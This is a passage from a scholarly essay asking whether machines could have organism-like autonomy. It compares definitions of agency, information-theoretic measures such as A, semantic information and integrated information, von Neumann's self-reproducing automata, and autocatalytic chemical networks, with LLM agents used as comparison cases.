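| Goal-directedness | Its organization steers it towards states in which it can survive | A thermostat, whose target comes from outside |
| Agency | It changes how it deals with its surroundings in the light of what may happen | A regulator that corrects errors in variables someone else chose |
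| Open-endedness | It can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success | A program that adjusts numbers within a fixed set of options |

In this account, agency depends on anticipation. Every constraint in a living system decays, so the system has to rebuild each one before it fails. What the system does now therefore depends on what it will need later. Anticipation here means this dependence, not conscious foresight or a separate prediction module. It becomes agency when the system also uses this organization to select among ways of dealing with its surroundings.

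They borrow Bickhard's account of how such a choice can be wrong. Each way of interacting presupposes that conditions are right for it to help the system survive, and this may be false. A bacterium that swam towards a sweetener it couldn't digest would be making this kind of error, even though nobody had given it a goal.

López-Díaz and Gershenson arrive at an ordering by removing relations one at a time from a model of a cell. The model is by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, and they have added sensing and response to it. Without sensing and response, the system still makes itself but can't adjust how it interacts with its environment. When they also remove the separate instructions, which correspond to genes, the only memory left is in the structure of the materials. After further removals, the model splits into two parts. One retains traces of its past but doesn't make what it needs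 to continue, and the other is a small loop of processes that maintain each other.

Under the ordering rule, one model ranks at or below another if the second has every relation the first has. The full cell therefore ranks above both parts, but neither part ranks above the other, because each has relations the other lacks. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order.

The same thing happens outside the model. Viruses evolve without maintaining themselves. Chemists have made vesicles, tiny closed sacs, that grow and reproduce, and López-Díaz and Gershenson expect them to show little or no anticipation. Lineages can also lose abilities or come to depend on a host for them, as tapeworms do for digestion. These cases contradict the idea of a single ladder, on which a higher system can do everything a lower one can.

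*A Matter of Time* isn't entirely consistent about this, since it also calls the four conditions "nested". That description fits only the biological route the theory concentrates on, where autonomy supports goal-directedness, goal-directedness supports agency, and agency supports open-endedness. The mathematics is also unfinished. López-Díaz and Gershenson can represent a system that revises its expectations or rewires the connections among a given set of variables. They don't yet have a full account of how a system acquires new variables, which it must do to be open-ended.

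If they are right, the "point" in premise 4 may not exist. A machine could become very good at prediction, as many AI systems are, without getting any closer to maintaining itself, or it could maintain itself without anticipating anything. In either case, more complexity wouldn't necessarily add the missing ability.

### Easier and harder tests

AI researchers usually work with a much less demanding definition. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) points out that even an electric door interacts with its environment. The definition is useful to engineers because it covers everything they might want to design.

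The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals helps us predict its behavior. He calls this approach the intentional stance. People take it when they expect a chess program to protect its queen. Tomczyk reports that on this view, it is pointless to ask whether a system is really autonomous once the approach has predicted its behavior.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders begin with an even broader notion of agency. According to van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, they count any system that initiates a change in its environment as an agent, and they accept that a person is no different from an earthquake in this respect. She objects that calling something an "agent" then explains no more than calling it a "cause" or a "force".

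Floridi and Sanders also give three narrower criteria, which largely answer her objection. A system is interactive if it and its environment act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an outside trigger, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes. An earthquake isn't adaptable, because it doesn't change its rules. But whether a system meets these criteria depends on how much detail an observer includes. A learning program seems to change its rules to someone who sees only its behaviour, while someone reading the code sees a fixed procedure for updating numbers.

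van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want something in between, which requires neither life nor consciousness. For them, what an agent does must trace back to what it has learned as an individual. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables qualifies. Single-celled organisms don't, because on their account the way such an organism reacts to light depends on its kind and not on its own history.

Kantian autonomy is more demanding still. It is self-legislation, or governing oneself by rules of one's own making, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think this requires some form of consciousness. The philosopher Donald Davidson sets a similar standard for agency. As Tomczyk explains, he holds that an agent needs beliefs and intentions, which require language, so only humans qualify.

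The table applies six of these tests to six systems. The people who devised the tests judged only some of these cases, so most entries are inferences from the definitions.

| System | Textbook | Intentional stance | Floridi and Sanders's three criteria | Barandiaran and colleagues | *A Matter of Time* (agency) | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, but with little gain | No | No | No | No |
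| Virus outside a cell | Doubtful | Sometimes useful | No | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Ecosystem | Doubtful | Rarely useful | Probably | Doubtful | Not shown | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Not shown | Disputed |
| LLM agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |

The thermostat fails Floridi and Sanders's test because it changes state only when the temperature changes or someone adjusts it. An LLM agent passes because its loop keeps running without new prompts, and the notes it saves can change how it behaves later. The agent fails the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues because people keep it running and supply its task. Barandiaran and Lola Almendros later came to a similar conclusion about language models themselves. Whether a goal that people supply could ever become the machine's own is a separate dispute.

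López-Díaz and Gershenson allow that a language model could be part of a larger system that maintained itself, but the agent would then be the whole system. They are also cautious about calling institutions agents. A company plans and remembers, but someone would have to show that the company itself regenerates its own constraints, not merely that its employees do so in their own bodies.

An ecosystem is a doubtful case for a different reason. Plants, grazers and decomposers depend on one another, so it may well qualify as a network of interdependent processes, but it seems to have no way, as a whole, of regulating how it interacts with its surroundings. A forest can recover from a fire because each species regrows, without anything in it detecting a threat to the forest.

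The bacterium does better than the LLM agent on tests of self-maintenance. The LLM agent does at least as well on tests of flexible behaviour, and can even write down rules and follow them, so neither is simply more of an agent than the other.

### Autonomy without life

Enactivists have developed one version of Varela's wider notion of autonomy, called sensorimotor autonomy. In this version, the processes that keep one another going are patterns of sensing and moving, so in principle the system need not be alive.

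The usual example is a habit such as smoking, which persists because each cigarette strengthens the pattern that leads to the next. The pattern tends to weaken if the smoker stops, so smoking is good for the habit even though it harms the body. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that norms can arise at this level. They say the need to maintain habits or coherent behaviour can govern action as much as the need to survive, and they think robot models could explore this.

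A robot could conceivably have self-sustaining habits while people charged its battery and replaced its motors. It might then be autonomous in its sensing and acting without being alive, but it wouldn't have organism-like autonomy, because people would be maintaining it. Its norms would concern its habits, and it might have no tendency to protect its battery.

Tomczyk tests the proposal on two kinds of existing system. The first is a person working so closely with a device that each continually affects the other. She argues that the pair forms a single system that has a boundary, is the source of its own activity and pursues something of value to itself. The second is an organized group, for which she draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He held that a social system consists of communications, not people, and that each communication leads to further ones, together forming a closed network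 that keeps producing itself.

She also describes how a group can have norms that nobody outside it imposed. For example, people in a queue behave as they do because of the queue, although none of them could produce that effect alone. She admits that the queue is a weak example of an agent because it has hardly any goal of its own.

John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce its members, who come from biological processes outside it, and that those members can leave or belong to several groups at once. He also thinks Luhmann never explains how communications arise from the people who make them. This objection to Luhmann seems to apply to messages as well as to conversations, since something has to turn each one into the next.

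Tomczyk concludes that life is not necessary for autonomous agency, but her examples suggest only that an agent need not be a single organism. In both cases, as she acknowledges, living people supply the energy and the values. Without the person, the device does nothing that matters to it, and a company whose staff all left would soon stop communicating. She sets wholly artificial systems aside as a separate question, so her examples don't show whether a system with no living parts could be autonomous.

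If communications alone can form an autonomous system, as Luhmann's theory holds, then a group of LLM agents whose messages kept prompting further messages might qualify too. Excluding the group would take another requirement, such as precariousness or upkeep of the hardware. But a company's communications don't maintain its employees' bodies either, so requiring upkeep could exclude the company too.

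### What turns on the choice

Premise 4 is trivial under the textbook definition of an agent. A thermostat already counts as an agent, so a self-sustaining computer would too, but not because it sustains itself. Self-maintenance is similarly irrelevant under Dennett's test, because people can usefully ascribe goals to a chess program that does nothing to keep itself running.

The Kantian test has the opposite problem, because a bacterium fails it even though the argument uses a bacterium as its model of a self-sustaining system. Self-maintenance therefore isn't enough for Kantian autonomy, and a machine that matched a bacterium in every respect would also lack it. Someone could reasonably care most about Kantian autonomy, perhaps because it bears on moral responsibility, but they would need a different argument to show that machines could have it.

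Other strict criteria, such as requiring an individual to have a membrane made by metabolism, would exclude computers by definition. The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, with adaptivity included, are the best available test for the argument. Under them, the bacterium qualifies as an agent and the thermostat doesn't, and their wording doesn't refer to what a system is made of.

A network of decaying processes that sustains itself and acts to avoid breakdown sounds very much like an organism, so this may still be a description of life in more abstract language. Tomczyk expects that an artificial agent of this kind would function like an organism and might count as artificial life. A critic could go further and call any such machine alive by definition, but that wouldn't show whether anyone could build one.

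## Attempts to measure autonomy

The claim that machines have "almost no autonomy" seems to place them low on a scale, which would require a decision about what to measure, a unit and a method of measurement. The evaluation group METR provides all three for task autonomy by reporting how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. Organism-like autonomy has no agreed unit, partly because artificial life researchers don't agree on a definition. Froese and colleagues say this disagreement makes progress hard to measure.

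In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008), Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues proposed a tentative measure of autonomy, expressed in bits. They remarked that such proposals were surprisingly rare.

### Entropy and information

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy before someone tosses it, and a two-headed coin has none. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. The formula adds up a term for each possible outcome, where p is that outcome's probability:

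```
H = −Σ p log₂ p
```

Mutual information is how much an observer's uncertainty about one thing falls when they learn another. If a friend truthfully reports the result of a fair coin toss, the report carries 1 bit. Conditional mutual information is how much the uncertainty falls for an observer who already knows a third thing. If the observer has already seen a photograph of the landed coin, the friend's report adds 0 bits.

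Bertschinger and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the environment's past and wants to predict a system's next state. The system's autonomy, A, is how much it helps to know the system's present state as well:

```
A = H(next state | environment's past)
    − H(next state | environment's past, present state)
```

The upright bar means "given". The entropy on the first line is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows only the environment's past. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this part *non-heteronomy*, meaning that outside events do not determine the system. The second line subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows the system's state, so that pure chance doesn't count as autonomy.

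### A switch and a clock

Suppose a switch holds one bit, 0 or 1. At each step it copies its environment's previous value, and the environment changes at random. An observer who knows the environment's past can already predict the switch perfectly, so the switch scores 0 bits.

A clock also holds one bit, which flips at every step regardless of the environment. It started at 0 or 1 with equal probability, so an observer who knows only the environment has 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state. A clock at 0 will next be at 1, so knowing its present state removes all of this uncertainty, and the clock scores 1 bit.

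| One-bit system | Uncertainty given the environment's past | Uncertainty given its present state too | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch that copies its environment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Clock that flips at every step | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin that someone tosses at every step | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Coin that someone tossed once and left on a table | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

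The coin on the table scores as high as the clock, although it does nothing. Bertschinger's 2009 research report describes a close relationship between autonomy in this sense and memory. The coin is a very simple memory because it stays as it landed.

A therefore measures independence from the surroundings, not self-maintenance. Someone could replace the clock's battery every month without affecting its score. The score also depends on what the observer knows at the start. If the observer knew that the clock began at 0, every later state would be predictable and A would be 0, even though the clock worked the same way.

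Computers rank well above the bottom of this scale. An idle memory chip that held a billion independent random bits would score a billion bits, so anyone who says machines have almost no autonomy must be measuring something else.

### When the system and its environment affect each other

Bertschinger and colleagues say that A works well if the system cannot influence its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment's past and using the mutual information between the system's present and next states. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) write this second measure as A* in *The Information Theory of Individuality*.

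It can be hard to know which measure to use. Suppose the system is a clock, and a lamp in its environment copies it. Or suppose the clock is in the environment, and the system is a switch that copies it. In both cases the observer records two bits that flip at every step and always differ from each other, so A is 0 and A* is 1, even though the system controls the lamp in the first case and the environment controls the system in the second.

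An experiment can distinguish the two cases by forcing each system to a wrong value. The clock stays out of sync from then on, whereas the switch goes back to copying at the next step. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for such cases, but using it requires knowing how the parts interact.

Even the causal version is problematic when the system and its environment produce an effect only in combination. Suppose a system's next state is 1 if its present bit differs from the environment's and 0 if they match. If both bits are random, neither alone helps to predict the next state, but together they determine it. A is 1 bit and A* is 0, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of the effect is due to the system and how much to the environment.

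In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021), Albantakis compared these measures and many others on 97 simulated agents. She evolved the agents to follow a path on which symbols marked left and right turns. Each agent had a small network with at most four internal units. In the easiest version of the task, each symbol always had the same meaning. In the two harder versions, the meanings changed at random between trials, so it helped an agent to learn and remember them.

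Albantakis used the last four steps of sensor input as the environment's past. A was about 0 bits for agents from the easiest task and about 1 bit for the others. The extra bit probably recorded which symbol meant left. The agents had learned this from their environment, so the bit might disappear if the calculation covered a longer history. With a short history, A therefore includes memories that came from outside. She warns that with a long enough history, A may measure only random noise inside the system.

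The causal version of A varied considerably among agents that had all completed the same task, so two systems can perform equally well and still differ in how far their own mechanisms determine their behaviour. This supports Froese and colleagues' advice to keep behavioural and constitutive autonomy separate, although the study doesn't cover self-maintenance.

### Prediction, survival and goals

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, offers a measure that is easier to apply to ordinary data. In Granger causality, one variable causes another if its past helps predict the other's future. A variable has G-autonomy to the extent that adding its own past improves predictions of its future made from the past of outside variables. Seth tested this measure on a predator-prey simulation, in which evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy.

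Seth's G-autonomy is closely related to the information measures. Barnett, Barrett and Seth show in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that, for variables that follow a bell curve, Granger causality is equivalent to a form of conditional mutual information. G-autonomy therefore probably shares A's main weakness, which is that a system can score well without doing anything to preserve itself. A deep lake would score well because it warms and cools slowly, so yesterday's water temperature is a good guide to today's.

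In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a measure based on survival. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing. To measure it, an investigator scrambles the correlations between systems and their surroundings and checks whether the systems survive less well.

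Rocks and hurricanes have very little semantic information. Rocks moved from one field to another crumble no faster over the following year, and hurricanes moved to another patch of warm ocean are about as strong an hour later. Birds that have hidden food have a lot of semantic information. If they are moved to an unfamiliar forest, they are more likely to die within the year, because their memories no longer match their surroundings.

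Kolchinsky and Wolpert also work through a simulated agent that looks for food. The food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. Because the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. These cases have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the semantic information is about 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are accurate but don't help the agent.

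Information can also harm the agent. In another version of the model, the agent moves away from the food, so it would do better if its information were scrambled. The measure is closer to organism-like autonomy than A is, because it evaluates information by its effect on the system's own existence. But the simulated agent doesn't build or repair anything. It "dies" because the model's designers gave it a death state, which is an extrinsic limit in McShaffrey and colleagues' sense.

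Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. The amount depends on the boundary, timescale, starting conditions and measure of survival that the investigator chooses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy in the system's states as a sign that it still exists, but acknowledge that this doesn't show whether it has kept its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

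Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, argues that an autonomous agent needs a goal built into it as well as organisational closure, and that so far only organisms have both. His version of closure is looser than closure of constraints, since he counts a whirlpool as closed. He therefore needs the goal requirement to exclude whirlpools.

Farnsworth then counts an organism's nested goal-directed control loops, a number he calls "will-nestedness". He describes five stages in evolution, from keeping internal conditions steady to using memory and a model of oneself to evaluate possible actions. The count seems less useful for machines. Some chemical factories have controllers that set targets for other controllers, so their count could be high, but the goals belong to the engineers. Before using the count, someone would have to show that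 the factory had closure and a goal of its own.

### Integrated information and a moving boundary

An investigator has to decide where the system's boundary lies before calculating any of these scores. Krakauer and colleagues propose finding it by starting with a few variables and adding more. If autonomy rises and the flow of new information from the environment falls, the added variables probably belong to the system. The researchers prove that neither A nor A* can decrease as the boundary expands, so they look for the point at which adding variables brings no further improvement.

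That point can be hard to find. Two unrelated clocks score 1 bit each but 2 bits together, so the procedure could treat them as parts of a single system. Albantakis likewise notes that measures of informational closure may give similar results for a set of independent modules and for a unified whole.

Integrated information, usually written Φ, avoids this problem. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness, but Farnsworth points out that people can use the measure without accepting the theory. The calculation finds the way of dividing a system in two that loses the least information about the system's past and future, and Φ is the amount lost. Dividing a pair of unrelated clocks loses nothing, so their Φ is 0. Systems without feedback among their parts also have a Φ of 0. Within a larger system, the boundary goes around the group of parts with the highest Φ.

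*Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, 2018) tested this on a model with three units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The environment influences the sensor, which influences the motor, which in turn influences the environment. The researchers added a connection from the motor back to the sensor and varied its strength.

When the extra connection was weak, all three units together had the highest Φ, so there was no separate agent. When it was strong, the sensor and motor had the highest Φ, but they hardly responded to the environment. At an intermediate strength of about 1.1, the boundary switched between enclosing only the agent and enclosing the environment too.

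Aguilera and colleagues propose that this movement is a sign of agency, because the agent connects to its surroundings at some times and disconnects at others. ΔΦ is the agent's Φ minus the Φ of the agent and environment together:

```
agency = average of |ΔΦ| − |average of ΔΦ|
```

If ΔΦ is always 0.1, the agency score is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If ΔΦ is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the score is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

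Aguilera and colleagues then evolved agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit while the light moved at random. They repeated this for 36 strengths of connection between the agent and its environment and examined the best 20 agents at each strength. Most had an agency score of 0. The main exception was around a strength of 1, where they suspect the task was possible but not trivial. By this measure, agents usually didn't need agency to do well.

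The result may partly reflect a flaw in the measure. An agent whose boundary never moved would score 0, even if it constantly adjusted how it interacted with its environment. The formula also leaves out normativity, one of the three conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues that inspired the study.

### Where an AI system ends

The switch's score can depend on where the system's boundary is, even when the switch and its operator behave the same way. Suppose the switch's environment is an operator who chooses 0 or 1 at random at each step. The score is 0 bits if the operator is outside the system and 1 bit if the operator is inside, because the system's present state then includes the instruction that determines the switch's next position.

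In the opinion piece *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, Lodwich (2016) proposes levels of autonomy from 0 to 6. He puts a vacuum cleaner at level 0 because it wears out and does nothing to counter the wear. He raises the rating to level 1 if the system includes the people who use vacuum cleaners and keep having new ones made.

An LLM agent raises the same problem several times over:

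| What the boundary might include | Effect on A if it is outside | Effect on A if it is inside |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Their instructions account for some of what the agent does, which tends to lower A | Their decisions become part of the system's own past, so A rises or stays the same |
| Training | With training in the environment's past, little may remain except the effects of chance | What the model learned counts as its own memory, so A can be very large |
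| A steady power supply | None | None |

Training creates the same difficulty that Albantakis found with memory. The model's adjustable numbers come from its training data and some random choices. If the environment's past includes all of this, along with every prompt and tool result, A mainly measures the lasting effect of random draws made when the agent generated earlier text. It would be odd to call that the agent's autonomy. But if the investigator ignores training, the agent gets credit for everything people trained it to do.

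A power supply that never varies has an entropy of 0, so it does not affect A, even though the agent would stop without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test can also miss this dependence. Moving an agent between data centres that all have electricity would not reveal its dependence on power, just as moving a hurricane between warm oceans would not reveal its dependence on heat.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure also counts only the information a system has about its surroundings, but much of what keeps a data centre running is technicians' knowledge of the machines. They mention a similar case, an artificial pancreas that monitors a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin, and suggest that a related measure could cover it. For a data centre, such a measure might show how much the machines' survival depends on knowledge held outside them.

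Engineers could get a reasonable estimate of how strongly recent instructions determine a deployed agent's actions by recording its prompts and tool results, restarting it from a saved state and changing one input at a time. This is much easier than repeating an experiment on the same living cell. Calculating Φ exactly is unrealistic, however, because it requires the probability of every transition between states. The three-unit model has 8 states, but a model with 300 such units would have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

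A more informative test of organism-like autonomy would be to remove one kind of support at a time and record how long the system lasts and what it repairs or replaces. If the technicians left, an LLM agent would replace none of the parts that failed, so it would score almost nothing on this test, however many bits it scores on the other measures.

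## Whether self-sustaining processes grow more complex

A lathe cuts parts for other machines, and each part is simpler than the lathe. Evolution, by contrast, has produced more complex organisms from simpler ones, from single cells to oak trees and whales. For premise 3 to be true of a computing system, its processes would have to build on their own results and become more complex, as living things have done.

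In 1949 lectures published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann observed that two opposite beliefs can each seem obvious. Anyone who thinks about evolution knows that organisms can have descendants more complex than themselves, but people familiar with machine tools expect the reverse, because a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it as well as rules for assembling it. If that were true of all machines, each generation would be simpler than the last.

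### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann argued that a machine below a certain critical size can build only things simpler than itself, while a machine above it can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the growth can become "explosive". By complexity he meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, not how intricate it looks. He had no way to measure this, so he used the number of parts as a crude substitute. He guessed that the critical size would be in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but he said he had no good estimate.

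He supported the idea with a design for a machine that reproduces itself. The machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts, such as girders, muscles, and devices that weld or cut. It has three working components and a description.

| Component | What it does | Rough counterpart in a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor, A | Reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts, using up the description | Ribosomes and the molecules that read genes |
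| Copier, B | Turns one copy of any description into two | Enzymes that copy DNA |
| Controller, C | Starts the copier, then the constructor, then cuts the new machine loose | Molecules that time cell division |
| Description, φ | A chain of girders whose side pieces spell out building steps in 1s and 0s | DNA |

If φ(X) is the description of a machine X, reproduction goes like this:

```
Start:         (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)
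B copies:      (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)
A builds:      (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)
C separates:   (A + B + C)  and  (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)
```

The parent ends up without a description here, but an extra copy at the start would let both machines reproduce again. Von Neumann avoided circularity by specifying A, B and C to work for any machine X before letting X be A + B + C. He used a description because it is a chain, which is easy to copy link by link, whereas a machine's parts connect in every direction and are hard to keep track of.

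The machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor interprets it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, point out that von Neumann drew this distinction before anyone had discovered the structure of DNA.

Suppose the description also covers an extra device, D. A parent made only of A, B and C will then build a child with A, B, C and D, so the child will have more working parts than its parent. The parent will also give the child this description, so the child's offspring will have D as well.

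The parent already carried the instructions for D, and von Neumann accepted that a description is as complex as the thing it describes, so new complexity has to come from changes to the description. If an accident alters the part that covers D, the child gets a different device and passes it on, because the copier duplicates the altered description as faithfully as the original. Damage to the finished device would affect only one machine. Most changes to the description of A, B or C leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but harmless and useful changes elsewhere can accumulate over generations. Von Neumann used inheritable mutation to exclude crystals, which multiply in a sense but which nobody wants to call self-reproducing.

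Von Neumann's design shows that machines can produce offspring more complex than themselves, but not that they will. He listed the evolution of increasingly complicated machines as a separate question, and said that answering it would require defining terms more clearly, especially "efficiency". *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) explains that artificial self-reproducers could not undergo Darwinian evolution until there were new mechanisms of inheritable variation. Von Neumann also left fuel and energy out of this first design. His machine reproduces but doesn't maintain itself, so it supports premise 3 but not premise 2.

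The guess of millions of parts may be much too high. Salzberg and Sayama argue in *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise* that much simpler replicators may satisfy scaled-down versions of the conditions for growth.

But computing power alone doesn't put a system above the threshold. Cotler and colleagues constructed a cellular automaton, a grid world of the same family as the Game of Life, that can carry out any computation but can't sustain self-replication beyond the trivial copying of static patterns. Its computations take place in moving "heads" that mark the cells they visit. A head halts if it meets another head or the other head's marks, so the heads can't pass information to one another.

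### Autocatalytic sets

A chemical network might sustain itself without any description. Kauffman proposed that such networks could have been a step towards life. They depend on catalysts, molecules that speed up reactions as enzymes do. In an autocatalytic set, every reaction has a catalyst from the network or its surroundings, and all the network's molecules can be built from available raw material, called food.

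Mossel and Steel (2004), in *Random Biochemical Networks*, give a formal definition. Let F be the food and R a set of reactions. The closure of F, written cl(F), is everything that the reactions in R can make, step by step, starting from F, together with F itself. In the simple case without inhibitors, R is autocatalytic if:

```
for every reaction in R:
   1. all its ingredients are in cl(F)
   2. at least one of its catalysts is in cl(F)
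and R makes at least one molecule that is not in F
```

Here is a made-up chemistry in which the food is a and b:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| r1: a + b → ab | ba |
| r2: b + a → ba | ab |
| r3: ab + a → aba | bab |
| r4: ba + b → bab | aba |
| r5: a + a → aa | bbb |

Reactions r1 and r2 form an autocatalytic set because they need only food as ingredients and each makes the other's catalyst. Reactions r3 and r4 also make each other's catalysts, but they don't form an autocatalytic set by themselves because they need ab and ba, which aren't food. All four reactions together do form one. Reaction r5 can't belong to any autocatalytic set here because nothing makes bbb.

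No molecule in this chemistry copies itself, but the set makes more of every molecule in it. The molecules ab and ba also meet the three conditions for closure of constraints, because each channels the reaction that renews the other. But nothing encloses them, so they don't yet form an individual.

r1 and r2 each make the other's catalyst, so in a pool that contains only food, one of them must first happen without a catalyst, which is slow but possible. After that, the two reactions speed each other up. If ab and a then happen to combine uncatalysed to make aba, r4 starts, its product catalyses r3, and the set grows from two reactions to four. The larger set uses the products of the smaller one, as premise 3 requires.

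### How likely such sets are

Kauffman argued that autocatalytic sets become almost inevitable as the variety of molecules grows. One model includes every possible chain of two kinds of unit, up to some maximum length, and every reaction that joins two chains into one. It has more joining reactions than molecules, because a chain of 20 units can form from two shorter chains in 19 ways. The last column assumes that each molecule has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catalysing any given reaction.

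| Longest chain | Kinds of molecule | Joining reactions | Average number each molecule catalyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 196 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 16,388 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 37,748,740 | 377 |

With a fixed chance of catalysis, allowing longer chains eventually makes each molecule catalyse enough reactions for a self-sustaining set to form.

Critics objected that the argument depends too much on its assumption about catalysis. At a maximum length of 30, each molecule in this example would catalyse about 600,000 reactions, merely because there would be so many reactions. Kauffman also gave every molecule the same chance of catalysing a reaction, although real molecules differ greatly. Another objection is that he used proteins, which, unlike RNA, can't replicate.

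Mossel and Steel showed that the argument needs far less catalysis. The average number of reactions each molecule catalyses need only grow in proportion to the length of the longest chain. The probability that a self-sustaining set forms approaches zero if the average grows more slowly than that, and one if it grows faster. In their example, where the food is every chain of one or two units, an average of four times the maximum length gives a probability above 99%.

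For chains of up to 20 units, that means catalysing 80 of nearly 38 million reactions, or about 1 in 470,000. For chains of up to 30 units, it means about 1 in 500 million. Sets will therefore still form even if the chance of catalysing a particular reaction falls steeply as the chemistry grows. Mossel and Steel also allow molecules to differ in how much they catalyse, so their result answers both objections about catalysis, though not the one about proteins.

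The result relies on occasional uncatalysed reactions. If every catalyst had to be present before its reaction first ran, each molecule would have to catalyse a fixed share of all reactions, which brings back the original difficulty. The theorem also leaves out both molecules that block reactions and side reactions that waste ingredients.

In simulations, sets appear at even lower levels of catalysis. *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) reports that with chains of up to ten units, the first sets appeared when each molecule catalysed about 1.2 reactions on average, in 6 of 1,000 simulated chemistries. These sets were large, averaging 1,222 of the 16,388 reactions, and removing every reaction they could do without still left 624 on average. A self-sustaining network in this model therefore tends to appear all at once rather than grow from a small beginning. Hordijk and Steel (2018) explain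 in *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life’s Origin and Organization* that small sets can appear when some molecules catalyse many more reactions than others.

Hordijk and Steel also describe real examples from the laboratory, a set of nine peptides (short protein chains) and a set of 16 RNA molecules. Nearly the whole metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* forms an autocatalytic set. *Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism* (Xavier, Hordijk and colleagues, 2020) reports smaller sets within the metabolism of microbes from ancient lineages that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide.

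### Sustaining without inheriting

A network can sustain itself for a long time without becoming more complex. Natural selection could improve it, but only if networks differ in ways that their descendants inherit.

In 2010 Vera Vasas, Eörs Szathmáry and Mauro Santos argued that self-sustaining networks of this kind may be unable to evolve. They studied the GARD model, which simulates clusters of molecules that help one another join the cluster. *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* reports that the networks could not evolve because their composition was not heritable. Even if a cluster's mixture of molecules helped it grow faster, its descendants didn't inherit that mixture, so selection could not preserve the advantage.

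The small chemistry above shows what inheritance would require if the reactions took place in droplets that grow and divide. One droplet might run only r1 and r2, while another also runs r3 and r4. When the second droplet divides, a daughter that receives some aba or bab can keep all four reactions going, but a daughter that receives neither runs only r1 and r2 until another lucky accident restarts the other two. If such accidents and losses are both common, droplets keep switching between the two states, so ancestry has little effect on which state a droplet is in.

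The finding does not rule out evolution in every autocatalytic network. Some of the same researchers later worked with Kauffman on a different model and identified conditions under which a network could evolve. In the kind of evolution Hordijk and Steel describe, a droplet inherits a set of reactions and mutates when it gains or loses a self-sustaining group of reactions, such as when r3 and r4 join r1 and r2.

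*Evolution before genes* describes a divide among researchers. Some think natural selection must have acted on chemical networks before molecules like RNA could appear, while others find evolution without genetic control implausible. *The hierarchical organization of autocatalytic reaction networks* takes the first view, partly because it is hard to explain how early Earth could have supplied enough of RNA's building blocks.

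Even if a network can evolve, selection may have few alternatives to act on. The number of alternatives depends on how many closed groups the network has. A closed group already includes every reaction whose ingredients and catalyst it supplies, while any other group goes on to add the missing reactions. The chemistry in the table has two closed groups. Hordijk and Steel report that the laboratory system of 16 RNA molecules has only one, and that a simpler version with seven has two. By comparison, a description with 100 binary links has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and von Neumann's copier would duplicate any of them. A self-sustaining network without a description might improve a little, but it would probably soon run out of heritable changes.

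So premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2. A machine that kept all its parts repaired would stay the same unless it could also vary and preserve useful variations.

### Replicators from random programs

Computer programs are well suited to this kind of inheritance because a computer can copy any string of symbols exactly. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves in shared memory with no set goal, and parasites evolved that exploited other programs. Avida, a later system, gave extra running time to programs that did useful calculations. Researchers wrote the first replicator in each system by hand.

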